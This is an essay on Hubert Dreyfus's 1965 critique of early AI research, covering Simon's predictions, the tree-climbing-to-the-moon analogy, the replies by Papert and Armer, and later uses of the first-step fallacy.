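# Climbing a Tree to Reach the Moon: Dreyfus's Objection to AI Progress and the Replies to It

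## The early predictions and the three questions in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Researchers announced the field at a conference at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956, as Brey recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), and within a decade it had programs that played checkers, proved theorems in elementary logic and solved algebra problems written in English. People disagreed early on about what these results were worth. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared them to climbing a tree to get closer to the moon. Defenders of AI have replied that anyone who grants that a machine has done one piece of genuine thinking has given up the claim that machines cannot think, and can only argue about how much they think. A third group regards much of the dispute as a quarrel over a word, like asking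 whether submarines swim.

### Computers, programs and rules of thumb

The machines at issue in 1965 were digital computers. A digital computer stores symbols, in practice as strings of zeros and ones, and changes them step by step according to a list of instructions called a program. It responds only to the form of the symbols. It can replace the string for "dog" with the string for "Hund" without any knowledge of dogs, because an instruction pairs the two strings.

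There were two reasons to expect that such a device could think. The first is that the strings can stand for anything, including numbers, words, chess positions and features of the world. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (the philosopher and his brother Stuart) credit this idea to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had reached it by 1955. The second is that a computer is a general-purpose machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one simple device, given the right program, can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out in rote steps. Apart from speed and memory, all digital computers are equivalent to that device. So a critic who holds that no digital computer could ever do some task is making a very strong claim, because it covers every program that anyone will ever write.

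Some tasks, such as long addition, have an algorithm, a recipe that is certain to produce the answer. Others have no such recipe, or have one that takes far too long. Suppose that every position in a board game allows thirty moves. To look six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, a program has to examine 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets the program examine only the promising options, with no guarantee of finding the best one. If the rule keeps three of the thirty moves each time, only 729 lines remain, but the winning move may be among those discarded. For example, "Never give up your queen" is sensible advice in nearly every chess position, but it occasionally rules out the best move.

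Newell and Simon built their early programs around heuristics. Their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, worked by trial and error, but it compared its current expression with the target and favoured steps that reduced the difference. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Newell got the idea of heuristics from his teacher, the mathematician George Pólya, who studied the rules of thumb people use on mathematical problems, and Simon got it from his own work on how people in organisations settle for a decision that is good enough. Both men thought they were describing human thinking as well as programming a machine, which explains much of their confidence in the predictions that followed.

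### Simon's address of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He wrote it with Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research uses mathematics to manage factories, inventories and schedules. Simon told the audience that their methods suited only "well-structured" problems, which have numerical quantities, a definite goal and a known way of computing the answer. He said most executive decisions are not like that. His example was a manager drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words rather than numbers. Simon argued that heuristic programs would soon let computers handle such problems too, and that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to humans alone.

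The evidence was thin, and Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. There was a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and there was the Logic Theorist. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music in what Simon believed to be the counterpoint of Palestrina, and a "competent judge" had told him that the result was interesting. On this basis he made four predictions for the next ten years:

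1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

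He summed up by saying that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

These predictions are harder to score than they look. Chess is the clearest case, since a champion either loses or does not, and a computer won in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem is harder to date. In 1977 Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch published a proof, done partly by computer, that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring regions distinct on any flat map. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* calls the conjecture important and credits computers with a share in the discovery, which is less than Simon forecast. "Important" and "considerable aesthetic value" are also judgements, and the forecast does not specify who should make them.

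The fourth prediction is also odd because it is about psychologists. It had failed by 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where the idea should have caught on early, and found that as late as 1969 the Center had run no simulations of thinking. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and 56 of those went on debugging and maintenance. Psychologists took up the idea of the mind as a computer after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon accepted this account of the delay. So the prediction missed its date for reasons that had little to do with whether the mind works like a program, which is a reason not to read too much into a missed date, in either direction. Conversable Economist suggests that the people who know a field best may be so excited by its advances that they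 understate what is left to do. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the forecasters were wrong about anything besides the timing.

In 1965, the year of Dreyfus's report, Simon was still optimistic and predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do any task a human could.

### A philosopher at RAND

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an unlikely person to assess these predictions. He went from Terre Haute, Indiana, to Harvard, where he wrote an undergraduate thesis on the philosophy of physics, and later held research fellowships at Freiburg, Louvain and Paris. The Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* (2017) records that he came back wanting to write about phenomenology, which few American philosophers then took seriously. Phenomenology starts from how things appear to a person in the middle of living and acting, and its leading figures for Dreyfus were Martin Heidegger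 and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*, he took from Heidegger the idea that practical engagement with the world comes before conceptual understanding, and knowing how before knowing that. Someone who believes this will doubt that a list of explicit instructions can capture what a skilled person does.

From 1960 Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had one of the leading AI laboratories. According to Brey, students told Dreyfus that his courses on knowledge and perception were out of date, because the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and his colleagues at MIT were on the way to building a machine that would know and perceive. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. Through Stuart, RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant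 to evaluate its AI research, which was the work of Newell and Simon. He presented his views in a talk at RAND in August 1964.

According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND had expected Dreyfus to be an impartial critic, and held the paper back for a time before deciding that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. RAND released it in December 1965 over the objections of Newell and Simon. At MIT, objections from AI researchers helped delay Dreyfus's tenure. He eventually got it, and left for Berkeley in 1968.

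The first part of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) does not depend on Heidegger, though it is fair to suspect that Heidegger's philosophy had already decided Dreyfus's view of AI. In it, Dreyfus quotes Simon's address, sets out the four predictions and compares the first two with what programs had done by then. A reader with no interest in phenomenology can check that comparison.

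### Three questions

Dreyfus opens by complaining that some philosophers assume robots will one day behave just like people, and ask whether we should then say that they think. Moralists and theologians single out love or moral choice and say no machine could be capable of it. Neither group says what kind of machine it has in mind. Dreyfus proposes asking the more modest question of how far a digital computer can be programmed to do the simple things that children and some animals do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns.

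That paragraph contains three questions, and in much of the later debate people answer one of them with evidence about another.

The question of principle is whether a machine could have a given capacity at all. One working example is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires a barrier of principle, a reason why no machine of the given kind could ever have the capacity, whatever its speed, size or program. The kind of machine matters because Dreyfus thought that there were things no digital computer would do, but ended his report by allowing that "non-digital automata" might do them in the long run. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) calls the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts a failure, but immediately adds that this does not show this sort of AI to be impossible.

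Another question is whether researchers can get there by continuing with their current methods. The answer depends on evidence about where particular methods have worked, where they have stalled and why. It can be no even if the goal is achievable in principle, just as people can reach the moon but not by climbing trees.

Even people who agree about what a machine does and will do can disagree about whether the word "think" applies to it. This dispute arose almost immediately after Simon's address. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without a careful statement of what the terms meant. Simon and Newell answered that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", in an exchange that Gigerenzer and Goldstein reproduce. The reply is bold but not very helpful, because the dispute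 is about what the words mean when they denote human behaviour. By September 1964, a month after Dreyfus's talk at RAND, the speaker whose lecture survives as *Time Is* had asked colleagues what would count as a demonstration of machine intelligence and had despaired of any agreement.

Turing had tried to get around the problem in 1950. He called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*) and replaced it with a conversational test, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when the hidden players are a man and a woman and the man is trying to mislead.

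A pocket calculator shows that the three questions can have different answers. It adds, so a machine can add in principle. But nothing about it suggests that its makers are on a route to a machine that can hold a conversation, since a calculator with twice as many digits only adds longer numbers. A laptop running a program that adds in the same way is a better prospect because it can run other programs too, but conversation would depend on those other programs, and somebody has to find out how to write them.

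In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, the philosopher Hauser (1993) argues that his calculator, Cal, thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. Most people accept both premises but reject the conclusion. Hauser replies that the usual grounds for excluding Cal, such as its lack of consciousness or of a will of its own, depend on traits we could not verify in other people either. The computer scientist William Rapaport disagreed, and *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reprints their 1991 exchange. Rapaport holds that calculators think in a weak, unexciting sense of the word but not in a strong sense. Hauser claims only that Cal thinks in the ordinary, generic sense, in which doing any one kind of mental thing is enough, so their positions are closer than they sound. Their disagreement makes no difference to what Cal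 can do or what its makers can build next.

In his entry on AI for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauser also draws a distinction that applies to all three questions. He separates whether machines can think at all from whether their intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. By level he roughly means how many sorts of thing a thinker can think about, and in how many ways, so Cal may think and still be at the lowest level. He takes Turing's test to address the question about level. A machine that passes has shown human-level intelligence, but one that fails may still have it and simply be bad at impersonating people.

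In his 1957 summary, Simon made both claims in consecutive sentences. The first, that machines now think, is about whether they think at all, and a handful of narrow programs might support it if the word "think" is used generously. The second, that machines would soon match the whole range of the human mind, is about the level they would reach, and Simon supported it with the same programs and the speed at which the field was moving.

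## Dreyfus's 1965 report: climbing a tree as progress toward the moon

Dreyfus argues in his 1965 report that the early programs gave no good reason to believe Simon's forecast. He first surveys four lines of research: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he finds a similar pattern, in which a program did something impressive on an easy task, researchers predicted a great deal more, and then the results tailed off. He admits that pattern recognition had no easy early successes. He says he judges the field only by its own members' predictions, since it would be unfair to judge it by the hopes of eager outsiders.

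### Displacement toward the goal

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, claimed tangible progress in AI and defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replies on page 17 that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree "could claim tangible progress toward flight to the moon".

The example works because the climber really does get closer to the moon. With the moon directly overhead, a man at the top of a twenty-metre tree is twenty metres closer to it, and has covered about one nineteen-millionth of the distance. But he can't get much closer by climbing, because trees only grow so tall. A taller tree would help slightly, but he would still need a rocket to reach the moon, and nothing he learns from climbing will help him build one. Dreyfus's objection is that early partial success does not show that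 the same route leads to the final goal.

In a footnote, Dreyfus gives the real example of an early program that answered questions about baseball, provided the user kept to a very small vocabulary and a simple grammar. A passage in the anthology described it as an "important initial step" toward finding out what goes on when people understand something. Dreyfus considers this absurd, which is a little hasty. If understanding a language is mostly a matter of having enough words and rules, then a program with a few of each is a first step, and the next step is to add more. His objection works only if understanding also takes something else, and by page 17 he has not yet argued that it does.

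### A continuum or a break

On the next page, Dreyfus describes two possibilities. Researchers may be moving along a continuum, where progress gets harder the further they go, just as gaining speed gets harder closer to the speed of light. Or they may face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree.

The physics makes the contrast clearer. Taking a particle from rest to 90% of the speed of light requires a certain amount of energy. Taking it from there to 99% requires almost four times that amount, and going from 99% to 99.9% almost twelve times. Still, every push makes the particle faster, and someone whose accelerator has stalled knows that more power will help. More effort does nothing for a man who is already at the top of his tree. (It is an odd choice for the hopeful case, since a particle with mass never actually reaches the speed of light.)

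The continuum thesis is that intelligence varies by degree, along one or many dimensions, with no break that machines cannot cross. Dreyfus defends the discontinuity thesis, according to which kinds of intelligent activity differ so much that methods which work for one fail for another.

Researchers can't easily tell which situation they are in, because results slow down in both. A climber also gains height more slowly as the branches get thinner. The record of stalling therefore doesn't show which situation AI is in, and Dreyfus needs to explain why the programs stalled. He looks for the explanation in how people do the same tasks.

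### What people do instead of searching

Dreyfus identifies three abilities that he calls fundamental human forms of information processing, and argues that each lets people avoid a search that a computer has to carry out.

The best-known is fringe consciousness, the use of information that a person never attends to directly. Dreyfus takes his example from Newell and Simon, who had asked a chess player to think aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works out that if he pushes a certain pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and capture the rook. Dreyfus calls this calculation "counting out", and computers are good at it. He asks how the player noticed the rook, since nothing in the transcript suggests that he went through the pieces one by one. Dreyfus thinks that cues from all over the board, which the player never considered separately,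 made the area around the rook look worth examining. In the same way, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a façade because one is dimly aware of the rest of the house behind it.

Simon answered that the player searches unconsciously. Dreyfus objects that if the unconscious search is fast and accurate, it is strange that the player stops it at the rook and continues slowly and consciously. If the search is poor, it is unclear what he gains by continuing it consciously. This is a good puzzle, but it doesn't rule out computation. A quick, rough process could propose moves for a slow, exact process to check, and a computer could run both.

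Dreyfus's evidence for the second ability, telling the essential from the accidental, comes from the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's successor to the Logic Theorist. They compared its steps with those of a person who talked through the same logic exercise, and found that the program accounted for everything the person did, with "five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". In one, the person applied two forms of a rule together, while the program handled them in separate cycles. In another, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which had no equivalent in the program. Dreyfus concludes that the person had grasped what the steps were for.

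Dreyfus is most convincing on a later version of the program that could plan. Newell, Shaw and Simon divided the twelve rules of the exercise into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes (such as reducing "P or P" to "P"), and four "inessential" ones (such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P"). The program ignored the inessential differences, solved the simplified problem, and used that solution as a plan for the full one. Dreyfus points out that the programmers had supplied the insight themselves by sorting the rules before the program began.

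The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean "press up close" when said to a child in a crowd, and "stand a mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Listeners make such a phrase as precise as the situation requires and leave the rest vague. Dreyfus thought that a digital computer could not do this, and that this was why translation programs had stalled. To settle the meaning of one word, the machine needs the context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings it also has to settle, so the process is circular.

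Papert (1968) answers this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an angry and often funny memo from MIT. By the same reasoning, he argues, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since one must know y to find x and x to find y. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A program can work with two unknowns at once and use each equation to narrow them down. Papert thinks Dreyfus mistook his own inability to think of a procedure for proof that none existed, though he grants that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that had to read, listen or see.

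In pattern recognition, Dreyfus says, people combine all three abilities. Someone can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical Cézanne, without using a list of traits that all his paintings share. He contrasts this with patients with brain injuries who can identify a triangle only by counting its sides and inferring the shape. He thinks these patients are the people who most resemble digital computers, and they cannot manage everyday life.

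### The four areas

Toward the end of the report Dreyfus sorts intelligent activities into four areas, according to how far each depends on these abilities.

| Area | Role of meaning and context | Examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | None | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation, trial and error in a maze | Yes |
| II. Non-formal | Essential, and never fully explicit | Riddles, ordinary language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | No |
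| III. Simple formal | Rules state everything explicitly | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Yes |
| IV. Complex formal | Rules are explicit, but there are too many combinations to go through | Chess, go, finding complex patterns in noise | Only to a small extent |

The division also covers mathematics. Theorem proving counts as a simple formal activity if a mechanical procedure can settle every question in the area, and as a complex formal activity otherwise.

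White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, goes through the areas in order of difficulty and puts the non-formal one last. Dreyfus's order is less tidy but makes his point clearer, because it puts each easy area beside a hard one that resembles it. Memorising syllables looks like the beginning of learning a language, and checkers looks like a simpler kind of chess. Feigenbaum had written a program that learned to associate pairs of nonsense syllables, and called this "a simplified case of language learning". Dreyfus replies that it is not language learning at all. The program only had to learn which item followed which, so it would have done just as well with red and green lights, and memorising more syllables would never lead it to meaning.

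That is a plausible example of a break, but the line between checkers and chess is a much weaker one. Dreyfus says that the difference between simple and complex formal systems "need not be absolute", and that a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind in practice because the number of combinations explodes. Papert estimates that a checkers position allows about 7 legal moves on average and a chess position about 30. Looking n moves ahead means examining about 7ⁿ sequences in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess, so a machine that can look six moves ahead in chess can look about ten ahead in checkers. This is a real difference, but a faster machine can look further ahead in both games, and there is no break between them.

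Dreyfus also wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Papert answers that this is absurd unless Dreyfus meant rare sequences of forced moves. With only five choices at each move, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences, which would take a computer three years to examine at a million a second. With seven choices, it would take about 2,500 years. So checkers programs were not winning by examining every possibility. By Dreyfus's own account, the best one, Samuel's, searched to a depth that depended on the position and then scored the results to choose a move. Dreyfus thought that checkers programs, unlike chess programs, did not need to discard unpromising moves along the way. Papert replies that a program can combine limiting depth and discarding moves in any proportion, so this too is a difference of degree.

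### The alchemist and the man who comes down

In his conclusion, Dreyfus explains the report's title. Alchemists managed to distil quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success encouraged them to spend several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. Their success was real, but they were working at the wrong level. No chemical operation turns one metal into another, so a better furnace or more recipes could not have helped.

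Feigenbaum and Feldman had opened their anthology with an idea from Paul Armer of RAND, that intelligence is a continuum on which programs were still low down. They wrote that nobody had produced any evidence or proof of an "insurmountable hurdle" along it. In a footnote, Dreyfus rewrites the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have, changing very little but making the philosopher's stone the milestone ahead. The comparison is fair, because the alchemists had no proof that their goal was impossible either.

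He then returns to the tree. The man inching up the last branches would resent anyone who shook the trunk and yelled "Come down!" But if he had come down and started work on fire and the wheel, he would have done more to reach the moon. Dreyfus adds that people did eventually make gold from lead, and had touched the moon (uncrewed probes had hit it by 1965), but only after they gave up alchemy for chemistry and then for the physics of the nucleus. Both stories are about choosing a bad route to a goal that people eventually reached, so they don't support the idea that thinking machines are impossible.

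Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together for the time being. A chess player who could spot a promising area and then have a computer count out the moves would be formidable, and a mechanical dictionary would help a translator.

Both comparisons are weak because they rely on hindsight. Everyone knows that trees do not lead to the moon, but in 1965 nobody knew whether heuristic programs were a tree or an early rocket. Papert prefers to compare AI with aviation. A critic who judged the Wright brothers' Flyer by its twelve seconds in the air at Kitty Hawk would have missed the more important fact that they had built an aircraft unstable enough for a pilot to control. This suggests that a better test than distance covered is whether a first step teaches people how to take the next one. Judging that requires knowing the technical details.

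### What follows from the argument, and what does not

With the images removed, the argument of Dreyfus's report goes roughly like this:

1. AI research had early successes in several areas and then stalled.
2. The successes came on tasks that a machine can do by going through possibilities step by step.
3. People do the harder tasks in other ways: they use fringe consciousness, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity.
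4. So the areas are discontinuous, and success in an easy one is no reason to expect success in a hard one.
5. So the boundary of what digital computers can do is near.

The weak claim, that early success proves little, is hard to dispute. It depends only on the second premise and the possibility that the hard tasks are different. If researchers begin with the tasks that suit their methods, they will have early successes whether or not those methods work on the hard tasks.

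The strong claim, that the boundary is near, requires the further premise that a machine cannot use step-by-step search to do anything people do without it. Dreyfus does not establish this premise, and in places he says so. He writes that there is no way to set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results, and that only experiment can show how far they will go. On page 64 he takes the slowdown to suggest that "the boundary may be near". By page 84 he takes the difficulties to suggest that it *is* near, and says that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". The argument he adds between those pages addresses whether a boundary exists but does not estimate where it is.

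Dreyfus argues that some information cannot go into a digital computer. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past form, but on a given day it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The list of facts that might matter is endless, so a machine could never check them all, and if it left some out, it would sometimes lose to an intelligent human. Papert replies that people also leave things out and lose bets because of it. The argument shows only that computers would fall short of an imaginary bettor who never misses anything.

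Dreyfus also accepts that the brain presumably obeys physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer with enough time and memory could solve the equations that describe it. This concession fits badly with any limit in principle on what computers can do, because a computer that fully simulated the bettor's brain would place the same bets, including any based on the goldenrod. Dreyfus dismisses such a simulation as useless in practice, since nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long, and he was right about 1965. But this leaves him with only a claim about which programs are feasible, and for that he depends on the evidence that progress was stalling.

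Papert disputes that evidence. He complains that Dreyfus never says how to measure stagnation, takes most of his examples from the earliest experiments, and draws conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Work may also stall because the program contains errors, the theory is undeveloped, the machine is too small, or too few good people are working on the problem. None of these is evidence of a limit on digital computers as such. One of Dreyfus's own examples also shows the risk in his method. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would register them as equal. According to Papert, some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one.

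Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh give a later and friendlier assessment in *AI prediction case study 2*. They credit Dreyfus, an outsider, with seeing the cycle of success, excitement, difficulty and stalling when the experts did not, and with understanding why ambiguity would be so hard for computers. They fault him for claiming that the boundary was near, and for failing to foresee that AI researchers would develop new methods to get round the problems he described. That seems right. If the old methods were like climbing a tree, one would expect to need new ones. But the new methods ran on digital computers, and Dreyfus had said that significant developments would have to wait for a different kind of machine.

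### How much an early success should count

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the kind of success. Let R be the hypothesis that the present methods can reach the goal, and S the observation of an early success. P(R) is the probability of R before the observation and P(R | S) is its probability afterwards:

P(R | S) = P(S | R) × P(R) / [P(S | R) × P(R) + P(S | not R) × P(not R)]

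Suppose the odds are even at the start, so P(R) is 0.5. Suppose also that an early success is 90% likely if the goal is reachable and 80% likely if it is not, because the first tasks are easy either way. Then P(R | S) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. For example, if 100 research programmes are on a workable route and 100 are not, 90 of the first group and 80 of the second will report an early success. So a programme that reports one has 90 chances in 170 of being on a workable route.

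Now suppose that an early success is only 10% likely if the goal is out of reach. The calculation becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), and the probability rises to 90%. It rises because a dead end now produces an early success less often, while a workable route produces one as often as before. Climbing a tree is almost no evidence about whether a man will reach the moon, because anyone can do it, with or without a space programme. Putting a satellite into orbit would be much stronger evidence.

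Ten independent successes, each with the weak ratio of 90 to 80, raise the probability from 50% to about 76%. But if all ten come from the same easy kind of task, they are not independent, and the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Someone who accepts the discontinuity thesis will therefore treat a long list of results in the simple formal area as little more than one result.

The same arithmetic limits how much the stalling supports Dreyfus. Suppose that a programme with an early success later stalls 60% of the time if its goal is reachable, since hard projects usually do stall, and 90% of the time if it is not. Then 54 of the 90 sound programmes stall, as do 72 of the 80 hopeless ones, and the probability that a programme's goal is reachable falls from 53% to about 43% once it stalls. To bring that down to 5%, stalling would have to be about 21 times as likely for a hopeless programme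 as for a sound one. These figures are all invented, and other people would choose different ones. But it is hard to think of reasonable figures on which a few years of slow results would have made a reader in 1965 confident that the boundary was near.

### From a man to a monkey

In the 1965 report, Dreyfus writes of a man climbing the tree, but people now usually quote the objection with a monkey. The phrase "first-step fallacy" does not appear in the report. Dreyfus credits nobody else with the image, though he thanks his brother Stuart in the acknowledgments.

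Dreyfus (2007), *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, discusses Cog, a humanoid robot that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out to build at MIT after Brooks had made simple insect-like robots. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had lacked graduate students and that progress had been slower than expected. Dreyfus sees an assumption here that human intelligence lies on a continuum with insect intelligence, so that any added complexity counts as progress. He says that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this way of thinking the first-step fallacy when AI research was just beginning. Dreyfus adds that his own brother, at RAND, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress "towards flight to the moon".

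The credit to Stuart rests on Hubert's word, given some forty years later. His account is quite believable, since Stuart was at RAND then and the brothers later wrote *Mind over Machine* together, but it doesn't establish whether the quip came before the sentence about the man or grew out of it. The idea behind Bar-Hillel's phrase is certainly older than the report, where Dreyfus quotes him on translation researchers who had solved many problems without noticing that these were the simplest ones.

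The man in the 1965 version can climb down, discover fire and start working toward a rocket. Nobody expects that of a monkey, so the later version, though funnier, sounds more like a judgment about what the climber is than advice about where he should be working.

Dreyfus gave a talk on the fallacy in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Müller (2011), in *Report for “The Reasoner”*, summarizes it as the belief that all the next steps are straight ahead and feasible because the first step succeeded. At the same conference, the philosopher Jim Moor warned of a "last step fallacy" in computer ethics, in which people refuse to take a first step toward ethical robots because nobody knows whether fully responsible ones will ever exist.

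In the 2012 article that came out of the talk, Dreyfus argues that calling something a first step assumes that a last step will succeed. A man who climbs a hill has no assurance that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. Dreyfus then goes further than he had in 1965, saying that there is no reason to think AI is even possible, and that if it isn't, talk of incremental progress toward it makes no sense. This last point seems too strong. A translator can tell that this year's program makes fewer mistakes than last year's without knowing whether any program will ever make none. But she can't tell from the improvement how much is left to do, or whether the same method will do it.

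The wording shifted again in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where Stuart's monkey makes progress towards "landing on the moon". The paper quotes Hubert's definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", and gives more recent examples of such claims. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and the language model GPT-3 was, by one description, a "step toward general intelligence".

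## The reply that one granted capacity settles the question of principle

The continuum that Dreyfus attacked in 1965 came from Paul Armer's *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, a paper in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. Armer treated thinking as a continuum with n dimensions rather than sorting machines into those that think and those that don't. Each dimension is a separate respect in which one thinker can be ahead of another. He compared this with transport. A lorry is faster than a mule and carries more, but the mule is better on a mountain path, and nobody needs to decide which of them really transports things.

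If machines are already on this continuum, however low, the remaining dispute is about how far they can move along it. According to the concession reply, which rests on this idea, anyone who grants a machine one instance of a capacity has given up the claim that machines cannot have it in principle.

### Armer's continuum

Armer quotes Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a writer sees no security against conscious machines "in the fact of machines possessing little consciousness now". The writer adds that a mollusc does not have much consciousness either. He is an odd ally for a defender of AI, since he wants his countrymen to destroy their machines before they develop further. His point is good but limited, because it removes a reason to think machines will never be conscious without giving any reason to think they will be.

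Armer also complained that critics keep raising the lower bound of what counts as intelligent. When a machine does something that people had thought required intelligence, the critics decide that the task never required it.

He was less concerned about an upper bound. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the book that grew out of the RAND report, Dreyfus (1972) quotes him as saying that it is irrelevant whether machines face one, because there is "no evidence that it is located close to" the machines of the day. That is a sensible view for someone deciding what to work on next. But it matters a great deal to someone who has promised to reach a particular goal whether the bound falls short of it, and the editors of the anthology had named human intelligence as their goal.

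Talk of milestones also fits badly with the n dimensions. On a single road, every traveller is ahead of another, behind or level. With two or more dimensions this is no longer true, and a traveller can make steady progress toward a goal without any prospect of reaching it. Suppose the only dimensions are arithmetic and conversation, and a person scores 3 on each. A program starts at zero on both and improves only at arithmetic. Its distance from the person starts at √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. The distance falls to about 3.6 when the program's arithmetic score reaches 1, to 3.2 at 2, and to 3 at 3. After that it grows, because the program keeps improving past the person's score in arithmetic and gets no better at conversation.

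Until it reaches 3, this program is making progress in the anthology's sense of "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Neither scale has a break, so the tree objection doesn't strictly need the discontinuity thesis. It is enough that a method improves some abilities and leaves others where they were.

Dreyfus blamed Armer's assumption that all intelligent behaviour is of one general type for encouraging researchers to generalise from their successes. In his 1972 book he put the four areas of intelligent activity in a new order, with ordinary language and other non-formal activities last. He warned that any such order was "misleadingly encouraging", because it makes the non-formal area look like just the most complicated one. He thought it was the most primitive, since people speak before they do mathematics, both in the history of the species and in the life of a child.

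### Papert on asking how much

Papert's 1968 memo argues at length for asking how much machines can do rather than whether they can do it. Papert separates three claims that he thinks Dreyfus conflates: that there is a limit in principle to what digital computers can do, that AI research has stagnated, and that the limit lies just beyond what programs have already done. Any of these could be true without the others. A field can stagnate for lack of money when no limit is near, and a limit can lie far beyond anything people want machines to do.

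Papert accepts that limits exist. No computer can draw a round square, or decide for every formula of the predicate calculus (the standard logic of "all" and "some") whether it is logically valid. But people can't do these things either, so such limits don't separate people from machines. He thinks that even a more interesting limit would have no bearing on research until somebody said where it was.

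Papert's main complaint is that Dreyfus asks yes-or-no questions where the right answer is "to some degree". He says almost everyone qualified to have a view on whether machines can be intelligent will answer that "some can and some cannot", and will then ask which machines and what kind of intelligence. Even if a program fails because the task is beyond its computer, one can still ask how a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. Papert says Dreyfus's theory of computation has no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

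This is a fair criticism of how Dreyfus argues, but some things don't come in useful degrees. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river is useless for crossing it. If understanding a language is like that, a program with nine-tenths of what it needs may be of very little use, and "to some degree" will be a misleading answer. Papert's complaint therefore leaves open whether intelligence can exist in parts, a question Dreyfus argued about with another critic five years later.

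### Fragments and simpler animals

The English philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed Dreyfus's book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He was not particularly optimistic about AI, and agreed that many tasks easy for people might need machines nobody had yet imagined. But he thought most of Dreyfus's arguments were thin. He saw that the dispute was over the principle that going from simple to complex is just going from less to more, so that more of the same will eventually solve the problem. Williams wanted to know why Dreyfus rejected that principle.

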